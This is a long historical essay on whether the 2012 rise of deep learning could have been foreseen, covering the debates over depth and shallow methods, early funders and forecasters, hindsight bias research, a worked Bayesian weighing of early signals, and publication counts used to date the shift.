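The k-means result from Coates and colleagues was a serious problem for the claim that depth explained the good results on small photographs. However, they did not test depth by adding a second layer to their own system and measuring the difference. The result was also awkward for defenders of hand-designed features, since k-means had learned its features from raw pixels. The system even resembled a CNN with one very wide layer, including units that output zero below a threshold.

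*NIPS 2010* (2010), a blog post from the conference where the group first showed the work, called it "The Deep Learning Killer". The blogger talked to Honglak Lee at the poster and reported that Lee agreed the work was a blow to the deep learning community. Lee advised moving on to larger images and more complicated data. One reader commented that a good shallow system did not rule out a better deep one.

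There was also a theoretical argument for depth. LeCun (2009) gave the example of checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 32 bits, a tree of simple gates, each comparing two bits, needs 31 gates in five levels. A standard two-level formula needs a separate term for every odd pattern, or about two billion terms. A shallow system may therefore have to be enormously wide to do what a deep one does with far fewer components, which fits the finding that k-means needed thousands of features. But nobody had shown that depth makes a similar difference in tasks such as recognising a cat.

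Better evidence came from the same laboratory within the year. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng stacked several layers of simply trained features and reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per class, they reached 60.1%, compared with 51.5% for the single layer. The extra layers seemed to help, though the new system also connected them differently.

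Doubters had a decent argument at the end of 2011. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark closest to real photographs, simple unsupervised learning was ahead of IDSIA's CNNs, which were trained by backpropagation. The argument held for about two months, until IDSIA reported a much better result in February 2012.

### Small images, few laboratories and much tuning

Most of the image results came from pictures that were tiny by the standards of computer vision. A colour image of a traffic sign at 48 by 48 pixels is 6,912 numbers. The ImageNet network of 2012 took in 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and the object could be anywhere in the frame with other things around it. The speech results were harder to dismiss as small-scale, but the network was only one component of those systems.

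The work also came from a small circle. ICML (2009) lists the organisers of a 2009 workshop on learning feature hierarchies as Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Kai Yu. With so few groups reporting successes, outsiders had reason to wonder how many failures went unreported and whether anyone else could repeat the work. The division between neural network and SVM researchers was less sharp than later accounts suggest, however, since Yu, who worked at NEC, was also on the team that won the 2010 ImageNet contest with SVMs.

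The difficulty of tuning was a more practical objection. Coates and colleagues complained that many feature-learning methods need careful choices of learning rate, momentum, sparsity penalty and weight decay, and that testing the combinations multiplies the running time. k-means has none of these settings to tune. SVMs had another practical advantage, since two laboratories that trained one on the same data with the same settings should get the same answer.

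LeCun (2007) had attacked this preference for problems with a single best solution, which mathematicians call convex. He pointed out that speech and handwriting researchers used non-convex models because these worked better, and that convex methods often had to be larger or slower to keep their guarantees. Training time for some convex methods grows with the square or cube of the number of examples, so training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images would take 400 to 8,000 times as long as training on MNIST's 60,000. That was a good argument against the more elaborate SVMs, but a weaker one against the linear SVMs that won in 2011, which scale much better.

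Even people in the field considered the value of depth an open question. The announcement of the 2011 NIPS workshop *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* listed whether hierarchical systems are more powerful among the "more controversial topics".

The speech work was the best evidence against these objections in 2011. It was not clear that outsiders could repeat such successes on photographs until 2013, when Andrew Howard, the sole member of a consulting firm's team, got an error of 13.6% in the ImageNet contest, well below the winning score of 2012. Deep networks still needed tuning, but a newcomer could now start from a published method that worked.

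### What the reviewers thought

Neural network researchers often complained about reviewers. In a collection of quotations by Deep Dojo, Bengio recalls having to pressure students to work on neural networks around 2000 because they feared that conferences would reject their papers. He says such rejections were quite common, and "for all the wrong reasons". An outsider might reasonably have taken rejection by experts as a bad sign.

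The best-known case is a workshop on deep learning proposed for NIPS in 2007. Corfield (2006), in *Back from NIPS 2006*, had already reported a revival of interest in neural networks after they had seemed obsolete. Yet the 2007 workshop took place outside the official programme, on the afternoon before the other workshops began. A notice on a machine learning blog, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, said there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. A reader asked in reply why the organisers had turned down the deep learning proposal.

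That comment is weak evidence of the organisers' motives. *Neuro-Thursday*, a page on the NIPS website, advertised the meeting for 6 December 2007 and described the "notable success" of the new methods. Other subjects were also left off the official programme. *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008) reports that a workshop on open-source software missed the programme in 2005, met a day early as a satellite event, and was accepted the following year. Deep learning had an ICML workshop by 2009 and an official one at NIPS by 2010.

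The other case concerns CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015) reports LeCun's recollection that a vision conference rejected a CNN paper, and dates the rejection to 2011. This is probably the paper that CVPR is usually said to have rejected in 2012, since CVPR takes submissions in the autumn for a meeting the following summer.

*Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, very likely by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), describes a system that labelled every pixel of a photograph as road, sky, building and so on. Its CNN applied the same filters to the image at several scales, so it could use both fine detail and the wider scene. A separate procedure grouped the pixels into a tree of segments, from small patches to large regions. For each pixel, the system then chose the segment that seemed most likely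 to contain a single kind of object. For a pixel in a car window, the best choice might be the segment that covers the whole car, because the window alone is ambiguous and a larger segment would include the road.

Farabet and colleagues reported record accuracy on three data sets, with 8, 33 and 170 classes. The system took less than a second per image on an ordinary processor, about a tenth of the time its competitors needed. The images showed real outdoor scenes, so the paper answered part of the complaint about small images and narrow tasks. The segment tree also contributed to the accuracy, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the CNN.

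LeCun's group had other papers rejected. A slide by LeCun (2013) credits a method for computing features quickly to a paper "rejected by every conference". But conferences also rejected good papers on unrelated subjects. *Decision by Vetocracy* describes one that ICML, UAI and NIPS rejected a total of four times, although its experiments covered 13 data sets and compared its method with two others. ICML accepted a similar paper that used one data set and made no comparisons.

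Reviewers' decisions were therefore poor evidence about whether deep networks worked, but they affected what people could see and when. The scene-parsing paper became public in February 2012, and ICML published it that June. If this was the paper LeCun remembers, the reviewers had seen strong results from a CNN on ordinary photographs before almost anyone else and were not persuaded.

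## Who expected the revival at the time, and what did they do about it?

Most of the people who expected deep networks to succeed were building them, and they rarely said when success would come. Between 2007 and 2011, Google, Microsoft and DARPA, the US military's research agency, heard their case and committed staff or money to the work. They argued mainly that networks could now learn from unlabelled data, although the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned only from labelled photographs.

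### What the researchers predicted

On 29 November 2007, Hinton gave a talk at Google titled *The Next Generation of Neural Networks*. In the abstract, he blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on a shortage of labelled data and on slow learning in deep networks. Pretraining was supposed to overcome both problems. Hinton claimed that pretrained networks beat other methods "when labeled data is scarce but unlabeled data is plentiful". Despite the talk's title, he was describing where the method worked, not forecasting that neural networks would take over.

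Hinton was less guarded in person. A blog post from two weeks later, *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets* (2007), quotes him calling the SVM "a very clever type of perceptron". The perceptron was a 1950s neural network with only one trainable layer. The joke had a technical basis, because an SVM compares each input with stored training examples and learns only how much weight to give each comparison.

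Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that SVMs and similar methods were "fundamentally limited" as a route to artificial intelligence. If ten yes-or-no properties describe an object, such as whether it is upright and whether it is in shadow, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 20 properties, there are over a million. If the right answer varies a lot between combinations, a method that matches templates needs examples close to each one. A network that learns each property separately can handle combinations it has never seen.

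They acknowledged that an SVM can in principle approximate any function, but objected that it would need too many examples and calculations. Their argument assumes that vision and language understanding break down into reusable properties, and that training can find them. In 2007 the second assumption was still in serious doubt.

LeCun came closest to predicting a takeover. In his slides *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) wrote that vision, speech and language would "ultimately" rely on deep systems, but gave no date. He presented this as the view of that week's deep learning meeting. He also accused machine learning researchers of wavering between "defeatism", which meant designing features by hand for every task, and "denial", which meant trusting that SVMs could learn anything. The following year, in *End-to-End Learning*, LeCun (2008) called SVMs and other shallow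 methods useful but said they "won't take us there".

LeCun also had evidence that did not depend on pretraining. At a summer school in August 2006, LeCun (2006) taught that backpropagation trains deep networks "reasonably well", especially if they have some structure, as a CNN does. The 2007 slides included a test on 58,320 cluttered images of toys. An SVM using the raw pixels misclassified 43.3% of the images, while a CNN misclassified 7.8%. When LeCun replaced the CNN's last layer with an SVM trained on the features below it, the error fell to 5.9%, which showed that an SVM could classify the images well using features learned by a network.

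Some colleagues evidently thought that only LeCun could get such networks to work. LeCun replied by pointing to a program that Mike O'Neill had published on a website for programmers.

Bengio was more careful in the 2009 monograph. He described the events of 2006 as "something that can be considered a breakthrough" and expected automatically learned features to become increasingly important as data and applications grew. But he did not assume that the features had to come from neural networks, and he suggested looking for deep versions of decision trees and SVMs as well. He also left questions open, including why training from random weights so often failed and whether poor local minima were really to blame.

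In 2010, Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA made a claim about the importance of hardware, and in 2011 it made one about CNNs for image recognition. Neither claim was a forecast about machine learning as a whole.

### A fair objection

LeCun argued for depth with the example of parity, or XOR, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *The Machine Learning Department*, an undated page from a machine learning blog, has a reply that existing deep learning methods, including deep belief networks, could not easily learn it.

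The pattern is hard to learn because partial knowledge of it is useless. Someone who knows 31 of 32 random bits still has only an even chance of guessing whether the total is odd. A network that has learned most of the rule therefore makes as many errors as one that has learned none of it, so the errors don't show which changes would improve it. The blogger noted that people had even proposed codes that rely on a noisy version of the problem being hard to learn.

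This was a good objection to the claim that depth is enough. It is weaker against deep networks for photographs, where partial knowledge helps. A system that can detect an eye is already better than chance at recognising a face. But in the late 2000s nobody could prove that partial knowledge would help with the useful tasks, so a theorist had reason to wait for experiments.

### Who put money or staff behind it

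The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, acted first. Its programme on neural computation and adaptive perception began in 2004 under Hinton, so it can't have been a response to the results of 2006. The programme trained students and brought together researchers who were then out of fashion. Bengio taught at its summer school in August 2007. *Deep Architectures for Baby AI* (Bengio, 2007) lists the first day's topics, including CNNs, what was wrong with shallow architectures and how to optimise deep ones.

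DARPA was next, asking for proposals on "Deep Learning" in April 2009. It had run a neural network programme for eight years from 1988, and funding then declined. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) quotes its reasons for the new request. Drones were producing petabytes of video a year, and training people to watch it was slow and expensive. A shallow system that had learned to recognise horses would need a large new set of labelled pictures to learn cows, but a deep one might already have formed a concept of furry, four-legged animals and would need far fewer. DARPA expected the deep system to form such concepts from unlabelled images alone.

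*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) dates the start of the programme to 2009, and DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) dates it to 2010. Probably the call went out in 2009 and the work began in 2010. The agency funded researchers at Stanford, New York University, Montreal, Penn State and Berkeley. One project produced a network that could analyse both outdoor scenes and English sentences, and the paper on it won an award for applications at ICML in 2011.

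Microsoft also heard the argument early. *Talks by Geoffrey Hinton* lists a version of the "next generation" talk given at the tenth anniversary of the company's laboratory in Cambridge, England. But Microsoft's speech group was the one that acted, by working with Hinton's students. It risked little, since the first voice search experiments needed only an intern, a few researchers and a graphics card.

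Google took longer to commit much to the work after learning about it. Peter Norvig, its director of research, was in the audience when Hinton spoke in 2007. Hinton returned in 2010 to give a talk called *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, and said that a student was at Microsoft testing whether the method worked for large vocabularies. Google's own large project began in 2011.

A Google employee with a background in robotics recorded this change of mind in a 2008 blog post, which now appears below *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. The blogger called Hinton's results "very exciting" and thought that real progress would require a return to networks with many layers. The blogger had found SVMs more pleasant to use because "you just throw data at them and press start".

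In June 2012, four months before the ImageNet result, the same blogger recalled feeling only "cautious optimism" in 2007. The evidence on scale had changed since then. Google's 16,000-core network classified photographs into 20,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, up from about 9.3% for the best earlier system. The blogger concluded that raw computing power was now the main limit on machine learning, whereas in the years of SVMs a computer a million times faster would not obviously have helped.

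### What forecasters expected

Shane Legg is the clearest case of a forecaster who noticed these methods and also acted. Legg had earned a doctorate at IDSIA and published yearly predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities. In his December 2009 post, part of which Fernhout (2009) copied to a mailing list, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average estimate.

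In the same post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg guessed that deep belief networks and similar methods could fill the role of the cortex in an AGI within ten years. He had spoken that Halloween to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg's last slide set out a scenario for the early 2020s whose assumptions included deep belief networks.

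This was a much bolder forecast than anything Hinton or Bengio had put in writing, although Legg named deep belief networks as only one of several candidates. He was guessing about one component of a future mind, which did not imply that neural networks would soon win image recognition contests.

*The Teenies*, Legg's general predictions for the 2010s, did not mention neural networks. Legg expected machine learning to grow because of more data, faster computers and better algorithms, but mostly out of public view. Legg also expected machine translation and face recognition to improve, but to stay limited to uses where errors hardly mattered.

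Legg also predicted that the market for graphics cards would collapse, because games would not need much more power. Readers objected, and one offered a bet that expensive gaming computers would still contain separate graphics chips in 2020. On 15 January 2010 Legg softened the prediction, saying that games might need twice the power for three-dimensional displays, five times for higher resolution and ten times for better graphics, which together would absorb a hundredfold increase. Neither Legg nor the commenters mentioned neural networks as a use for the cards, although Stanford researchers had already trained deep belief networks on them.

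In the comments, Legg wrote that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and that venture capital did not seem the right place to start. Later in 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to work on AGI. Legg had argued the year before that backing a single design would almost certainly fail, and that a funder should support several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. The founders were therefore betting that AGI was achievable, and only partly on neural networks. At the end of 2011 Legg kept his predicted dates for AGI and added that an impressive early version, with mostly learned vision, hearing and language, should appear within eight years.

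Surveys are less informative here. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, Baum describes working with Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel to survey experts at a 2009 conference on AGI. Judging by its title, the published paper is about how long it will take to reach human-level AI. A forecast of when that will happen does not show which method someone expects to succeed, and people who attend an AGI conference are hardly typical of AI researchers.

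### What a lay reader could have learned

An engineer who looked for this material could have found a lot of it. Hinton's 2007 talk was free to watch online, and a blogger who had lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s recommended it that December. Someone browsing the general press would have found much less.

The Register's article on DARPA explained the difference between shallow and deep learning, and named SVMs and hidden Markov models as examples of shallow learning. But it added "(ha ha)" after "artificial intelligence" and treated the project as a joke about livestock. A reader could have learned that DARPA was interested in deep learning, but would probably have concluded that the idea was silly.

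The *New York Times* ran a more serious story in July 2009 about scientists debating limits on AI research. *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), a discussion page, quotes the story's opening, which describes machines that wage war and chat with customers on the phone. The person who posted the excerpt objected that there was no reason to think "a rule-based process" could wake up. That reader still thought of AI as programs following written rules, the approach machine learning had replaced.

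Students had better access, particularly at some universities. At Toronto, a reading list headed *Relevant literature* began with Bengio and LeCun's chapter and continued with the deep belief network papers. Sterne (2008) announced in *Semantic Hashing, Deep Autoencoders and Universal Approximators* that a machine learning group in the physics department in Cambridge would devote its first journal club of the term, on 21 January 2008, to the subject. These were specialist courses and meetings, so they show what an interested graduate student could find, but not what most students learned.

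The people making the case for deep networks to other machine learning researchers held senior positions in the field, though conferences may have turned down individual papers. Hinton gave a tutorial on deep belief networks at NIPS in 2007, and the outline, *2007 NIPS Tutorial on: Deep Belief Nets*, has a section on what was wrong with backpropagation. Bengio was a programme chair of NIPS in 2008 and a general chair in 2009. Hinton and Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on SVMs, were both on the editorial board of the series that published Bengio's monograph.

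### Did they have the right reason?

At Google in 2010, Hinton argued that networks should learn mostly without labels, advising "don't try and use the answer to design feature detectors". A photograph of a cow shows its colour, its posture and how far away it is, while the word "cow" conveys none of this. He thought a learner should therefore work out what is in the world from images before attaching names to it.

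Hinton estimated that a small image contains about 100 bits of information, while a label that picks one of ten classes supplies at most 3.3 bits, because 2^3.3 is about 10. The group's largest image model had about 100 million weights. The labels on 50,000 training images supply only about 165,000 bits, far too few to determine that many weights, whereas two million unlabelled images supply about 200 million bits. Hinton said even that was not enough to prevent overfitting.

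The ImageNet network of 2012 had 60 million weights, but by the same calculation its 1.2 million labels supplied only about 12 million bits, since a label that picks one of 1,000 classes supplies about 10 bits. Overfitting was a serious problem, as the calculation suggested, but Hinton's group controlled it well enough that it limited a network trained on labels far less than the calculation implied.

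Someone in the audience asked whether Hinton would still use pretraining with 80 million labelled images and no unlabelled ones. Hinton said yes, and pointed out that pretraining had helped on TIMIT, where every recording had a label. Another questioner brought up the MNIST record that Cireşan and colleagues had just set with plain backpropagation.

Hinton, who had refereed their paper, called it very important work but stressed that it needed a lot of labelled data and carefully designed distortions. He thought that as computers got faster, researchers could put their knowledge into distorted training images instead of into the design of the network. This describes well what IDSIA and the ImageNet winners went on to do. Hinton still expected pretraining to improve on the record of 35 errors: "I bet you, it still helps". IDSIA's committee soon broke the record without pretraining, but this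 did not show whether pretraining would have improved the result further.

When someone asked what other problems the method might apply to, Hinton said it might be quicker to list the ones it wouldn't, and couldn't think of any. This was close to predicting a takeover, but he then expressed serious reservations. He called nearly all of computer vision "completely crazy" because it applied filters across the whole of a large image, as the 2012 network later did, whereas people look at a few well-chosen places. He also admitted he had no idea how such networks could handle logical statements about "all" or "some".

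Bengio's monograph and the DARPA programme likewise emphasised learning without labels. Alspector and Dietterich wrote in 2020 that the later successes came mostly from training on labels with backpropagation. LeCun and the IDSIA group had the better explanation for 2012, since both had reported strong results from large labelled data sets. But even LeCun had not settled on this explanation, and in July 2007 he called training "Deep Belief Networks" a necessary step for machine vision (LeCun, 2007). He may have meant deep networks in general, since he put the term in quotation marks.

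The mistake about labels did little harm to the researchers who made it. To use pretraining, they still had to build large networks, learn to train them and buy graphics cards, and they could drop the pretraining once it stopped helping, as Hinton's group did in 2012.

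## Was the shift predictable, or does it only look so afterwards?

People who know what happened in October 2012 tend to find the earlier results more telling than they seemed when they came out. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff began studying it in the 1970s, partly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls that the book described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that were "buried in noise" before the attack.

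### Fischhoff's experiments

In the first experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The sentence gave a different outcome to each group, so three of the four had false information.

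| Outcome | Probability, no outcome given | Probability, told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

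The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who knew no outcome rated it 4.28. Knowing the outcome probably has a similar effect on how we see the graphics-card experiments of 2009. They look central now, but they measured only speed, and a reader at the time could not know that a lack of speed was holding the field back.

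Warning people about the problem hardly helps. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and they still rated its probability 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A talk or blog post dated 2009 is therefore much stronger evidence of what researchers expected then than their recollections now.

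*Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but the factor of two comes from students judging unfamiliar wars and medical cases, and nobody has measured it for machine learning researchers. As a rough correction, someone who now feels that a well-informed observer should have given a takeover a 50% chance in 2011 might halve the odds, which lowers the probability to about 33%.

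Fischhoff acknowledged that some of what we learn from an outcome is real knowledge. We now know that convolutional networks kept improving as data sets grew, which is a good reason to think the small-scale results were better guides than they seemed. But an observer in 2011 did not have this information and can't be blamed for not using it.

### The signals that led nowhere

Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Any list of early signals compiled after 2012 has this problem, because whoever compiled it looked for results that pointed to neural networks. A fair test of whether the shift was predictable must also include the results that favored other methods.

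Three other approaches had successes that could have impressed an observer in 2011:

- Fisher vectors with linear SVMs won that year's ImageNet contest.
- A single layer of k-means features set records on CIFAR-10 and NORB.
- IBM's Watson, which combined a large number of separate language-processing techniques, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in February 2011.

All three had enthusiasts, but none became the leading method in machine learning. If wide, shallow systems had succeeded instead, histories would now cite the k-means paper as evidence that researchers should have given up on depth.

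The field had other candidates too. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) tracked the words in abstracts from the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Through the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed steadily with SVMs, Markov methods, Bayesian networks (which model how variables depend on each other) and evolutionary algorithms (which improve solutions by mutation and selection). Someone who knew only that there were five candidates would give neural networks a 20% chance of becoming dominant. The figure should be lower still, because perhaps the most likely outcome was that no method would dominate.

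Unlike the three approaches in the list, neural networks won in several fields. Broadly similar training methods had worked on handwriting, speech and road signs. People had also used SVMs for all sorts of tasks, but SVMs were already a standard method and their spread was no longer news.

### Weighing the signals with odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several signals. It uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

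new odds = old odds × P(signal, if a takeover is coming) / P(signal, if not)

The likelihood ratio for a record is how often methods that succeed set one, divided by how often methods that go nowhere do. If methods that go nowhere also set records fairly often, the ratio is not much above 1, and a record is only weak evidence that a method will succeed.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts at 5% and assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 to the digit results of 2006, 2 to the handwriting wins of 2009, and 3 each to the speech and traffic-sign results of 2011. The odds start at 1/19 and rise to 2/19, 4/19, 12/19 and finally 36/19, which correspond to probabilities of about 10%, 17%, 39% and 65%.

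Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the signals are independent, and these were not. Hinton's group produced the digit results and took part in the speech work. Schmidhuber's group won both the handwriting and the traffic-sign competitions. If the four results together provide only as much evidence as two independent signals with ratios of 2 and 3, the final odds are 6/19 and the probability is 24%.

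The overlap matters because a second success from the same people is less surprising. A win on traffic signs might have a 60% chance if a takeover is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 3. But an observer who has already seen the same group win handwriting contests knows that it is good at contests, whatever the future of neural networks. The chances might then be 80% and 60%, which lowers the ratio to 1.3.

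The starting probability matters at least as much:

| Starting probability | Four independent signals | Two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 24% |
| 10% | 80% | 40% |

The calculation should also include contrary evidence. If the k-means result was half as likely in a world where deep networks were about to take over as in one where they were not, its ratio is one half, and it lowers the 65% to 49%. Histories of deep learning seldom mention such results, so readers who rely on these histories will count only the evidence that raises the estimate.

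The example also helps explain which kinds of result should have changed people's minds most. A test on hidden data guards against records that come from trying many settings and reporting the best. Suppose a method that is about to take over sets a record 90% of the time on either kind of test. If a method that is going nowhere does so 45% of the time on a public test set but only 15% of the time on a hidden one, the ratio is 2 for the public test and 6 for the hidden one. Success in a new field guards against mistaking a method that suits one type of problem for one that suits most. A second success with handwritten digits does little to rule out that mistake, however well the test is run.

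None of the four results in the example fully combined hidden test data with a hard task unlike those neural networks already did well. The handwritten-word contests and the traffic-sign final used hidden images, but they tested symbol reading, which neural networks had done for decades. The speech results came from a harder field, less like symbol reading, but the researchers already had the test recordings. The large margins partly make up for this. The 2012 ImageNet contest combined hidden test labels with a kind of image on which neural networks had mostly failed.

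### Which year was the turning point?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun start their account of the revival in 2006, when deep belief networks made depth a respectable subject again. Many later writers follow them. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier write in *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) that the latest wave of research "officially began in 2006", but they take their division into waves from a 2016 textbook that Bengio co-wrote, so their judgement is not independent. The main problem with this date is that the method behind the excitement turned out to be unnecessary within a few years.

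Schmidhuber also disputes that the method was new. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, a reply to the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, Schmidhuber points to "neural history compressors" from the early 1990s, in which a recurrent network learns without labels to predict its next input, and the network above it learns a more compact description of the lower network's contents. After several levels, the sequence may be easy to classify. This resembles layer-by-layer pretraining and came more than a decade earlier. But for a forecaster, the age of an idea matters less than when someone showed that it worked on tasks other people cared about.

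Schmidhuber's own account, in SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), puts the turning point in 2010 and 2011. In 2010 the IDSIA team showed on MNIST that deep networks did not need pretraining, and a reviewer called the result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". In February 2011 the team had a fast CNN running on graphics cards, which Schmidhuber now calls DanNet after Dan Cireşan. In *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, he writes that many current commercial applications are based on what started that year.

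Much of this is right, since the team was using most of the ImageNet winner's methods by August 2011. But Schmidhuber goes too far when he says, in an interview with Serious Science, that after 2010 "everybody started" training without pretraining. Toronto, Microsoft and Google were still pretraining their speech networks in 2011. He also told SwissCognitive that DanNet had shown that deep CNNs worked far better than existing methods. This is fair for traffic signs, but DanNet's lead on CIFAR-10 in 2011 was small.

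*2012: Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* credits DanNet with winning four computer vision competitions in a row. The fourth, on finding dividing cells in tissue images, took place in 2012, too late to be an early sign.

Most general histories date the shift to 2012. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) opens with a vision researcher's account of the October 2012 meeting where the Toronto group presented its ImageNet result. The researcher remembered leading figures in the field insisting that the method wouldn't carry over to other tasks, and thought it had wiped out ten years of their work. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from those of the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same.

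The researcher gave this interview more than five years later and put the best rival's error at 27.03% when it was 26.2%, so the dialogue may not be exact either. But the shock in the room is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that everyone expected the result.

### What publication counts can settle

Counting papers is one way to test these dates without relying on memory. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2019) labels about 15,000 computer science papers on arXiv as deep learning, using software that groups words that tend to appear together.

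| Count | Material | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hao | AI abstracts on arXiv | Steady competition between methods, then neural networks pull ahead from 2012 |
| Klinger and colleagues | Computer science papers on arXiv | Deep learning had a 3% share before 2012 and 15% afterwards |
| Bianchini and colleagues | 260,459 documents in the Web of Science database | Growth of about 10% a year around 2005, a dip around 2010, 20% by 2018 |
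| Cardon and colleagues | Citations to work on neural networks and on rule-based AI | Neural networks clearly ahead from the mid-1990s; the series ends in 2005 |

Klinger and colleagues chose 2012 as the dividing line in the first two rows, so the higher share after that year doesn't show that a jump happened then. Any share that rises steadily will be much higher after a given date than before it. Their averages also can't be used to distinguish a jump in 2012 from one in 2011 or 2013.

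The third row is surprising, because the first boom came too early for deep belief networks to have caused it. The search terms explain much of this. They included "neural network", which matches any paper that used an ordinary shallow network as a tool. A search for "deep learning" alone found only 15,085 documents. Neural networks were evidently popular with engineers and scientists in the years when machine learning researchers avoided them. The dip around 2010 also makes it hard to argue that a general rush to neural networks began in either 2006 or 2010.

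The count by Cardon and colleagues ends too soon to date the revival. It also compares neural networks with rule-based AI, although their main rivals in 2006 were SVMs and other learning methods. Cardon and colleagues collected the papers in 2018, and if they counted older work by how often later papers cited it, part of neural networks' lead in the 1990s comes from citations made during the later boom. Their interviews are more useful. One researcher told them that neural networks were a "has been" topic until 2010, and that only about five laboratories in the world knew how to train them.

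Citations to individual papers are a more direct test. Bianchini and colleagues listed the five works cited most each year from 2000 to 2018 by the documents in their dataset, 18 works in all. The 2012 ImageNet paper had 7,177 citations. Hinton's two 2006 papers had 2,710 and 2,621, fewer even combined, although they had been out twice as long. The 1997 LSTM paper had 3,074, but none of IDSIA's image papers from 2010 and 2011 made the list.

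The citation count fits the view that 2012 changed the most minds, but it does not settle the argument over credit. Schmidhuber complains that people cite the wrong papers, and counting citations cannot show whether he is right. Many of the citing papers were also written after 2012 and cited work that was already famous.

Publication counts also lag behind researchers' decisions. A speech researcher who read Microsoft's Switchboard paper in August 2011 and changed direction the next day would probably have published the resulting work in 2012 or 2013. Although the counts are decent evidence of when most researchers moved to neural networks, they don't reliably show when researchers first had good enough reason to move.

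### What lessons have people drawn?

Hao concluded that a technique's dominance does not last. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, told Hao that anyone who had predicted the boom in 2011 would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong". Domingos also thought that a different technique had dominated each decade, so the era of deep learning might soon end. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems are still neural networks. The evidence for the pattern was weak, because it covered only about six decades and the winner of each was chosen in retrospect. Hao's article assigns the 2000s to SVMs, although its own count also shows steady competition in those years.

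Bianchini and colleagues see a common pattern in which a new technology booms, disappoints and then booms again once people have solved the practical problems. If so, a slump is weak evidence that an idea has failed. But the examples are again selected by outcome, because a technology that booms once and never returns isn't counted as a double boom. To judge whether neural networks were likely to recover, an observer in 2005 would have needed to know how often abandoned methods come back.

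*What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, includes plots in which one or two deep learning entries stand far above the rest in 2012 and almost everyone uses the method a year later. Watching for a single result well outside the usual range, as the plots suggest, would have worked for ImageNet but not for handwriting. The Munich network roughly halved the runner-up's errors on French handwriting in 2009, and few people outside that field changed course. The post also says the improvement started with object detection and then spread to speech, but the large speech gains were public more than a year before the ImageNet result.

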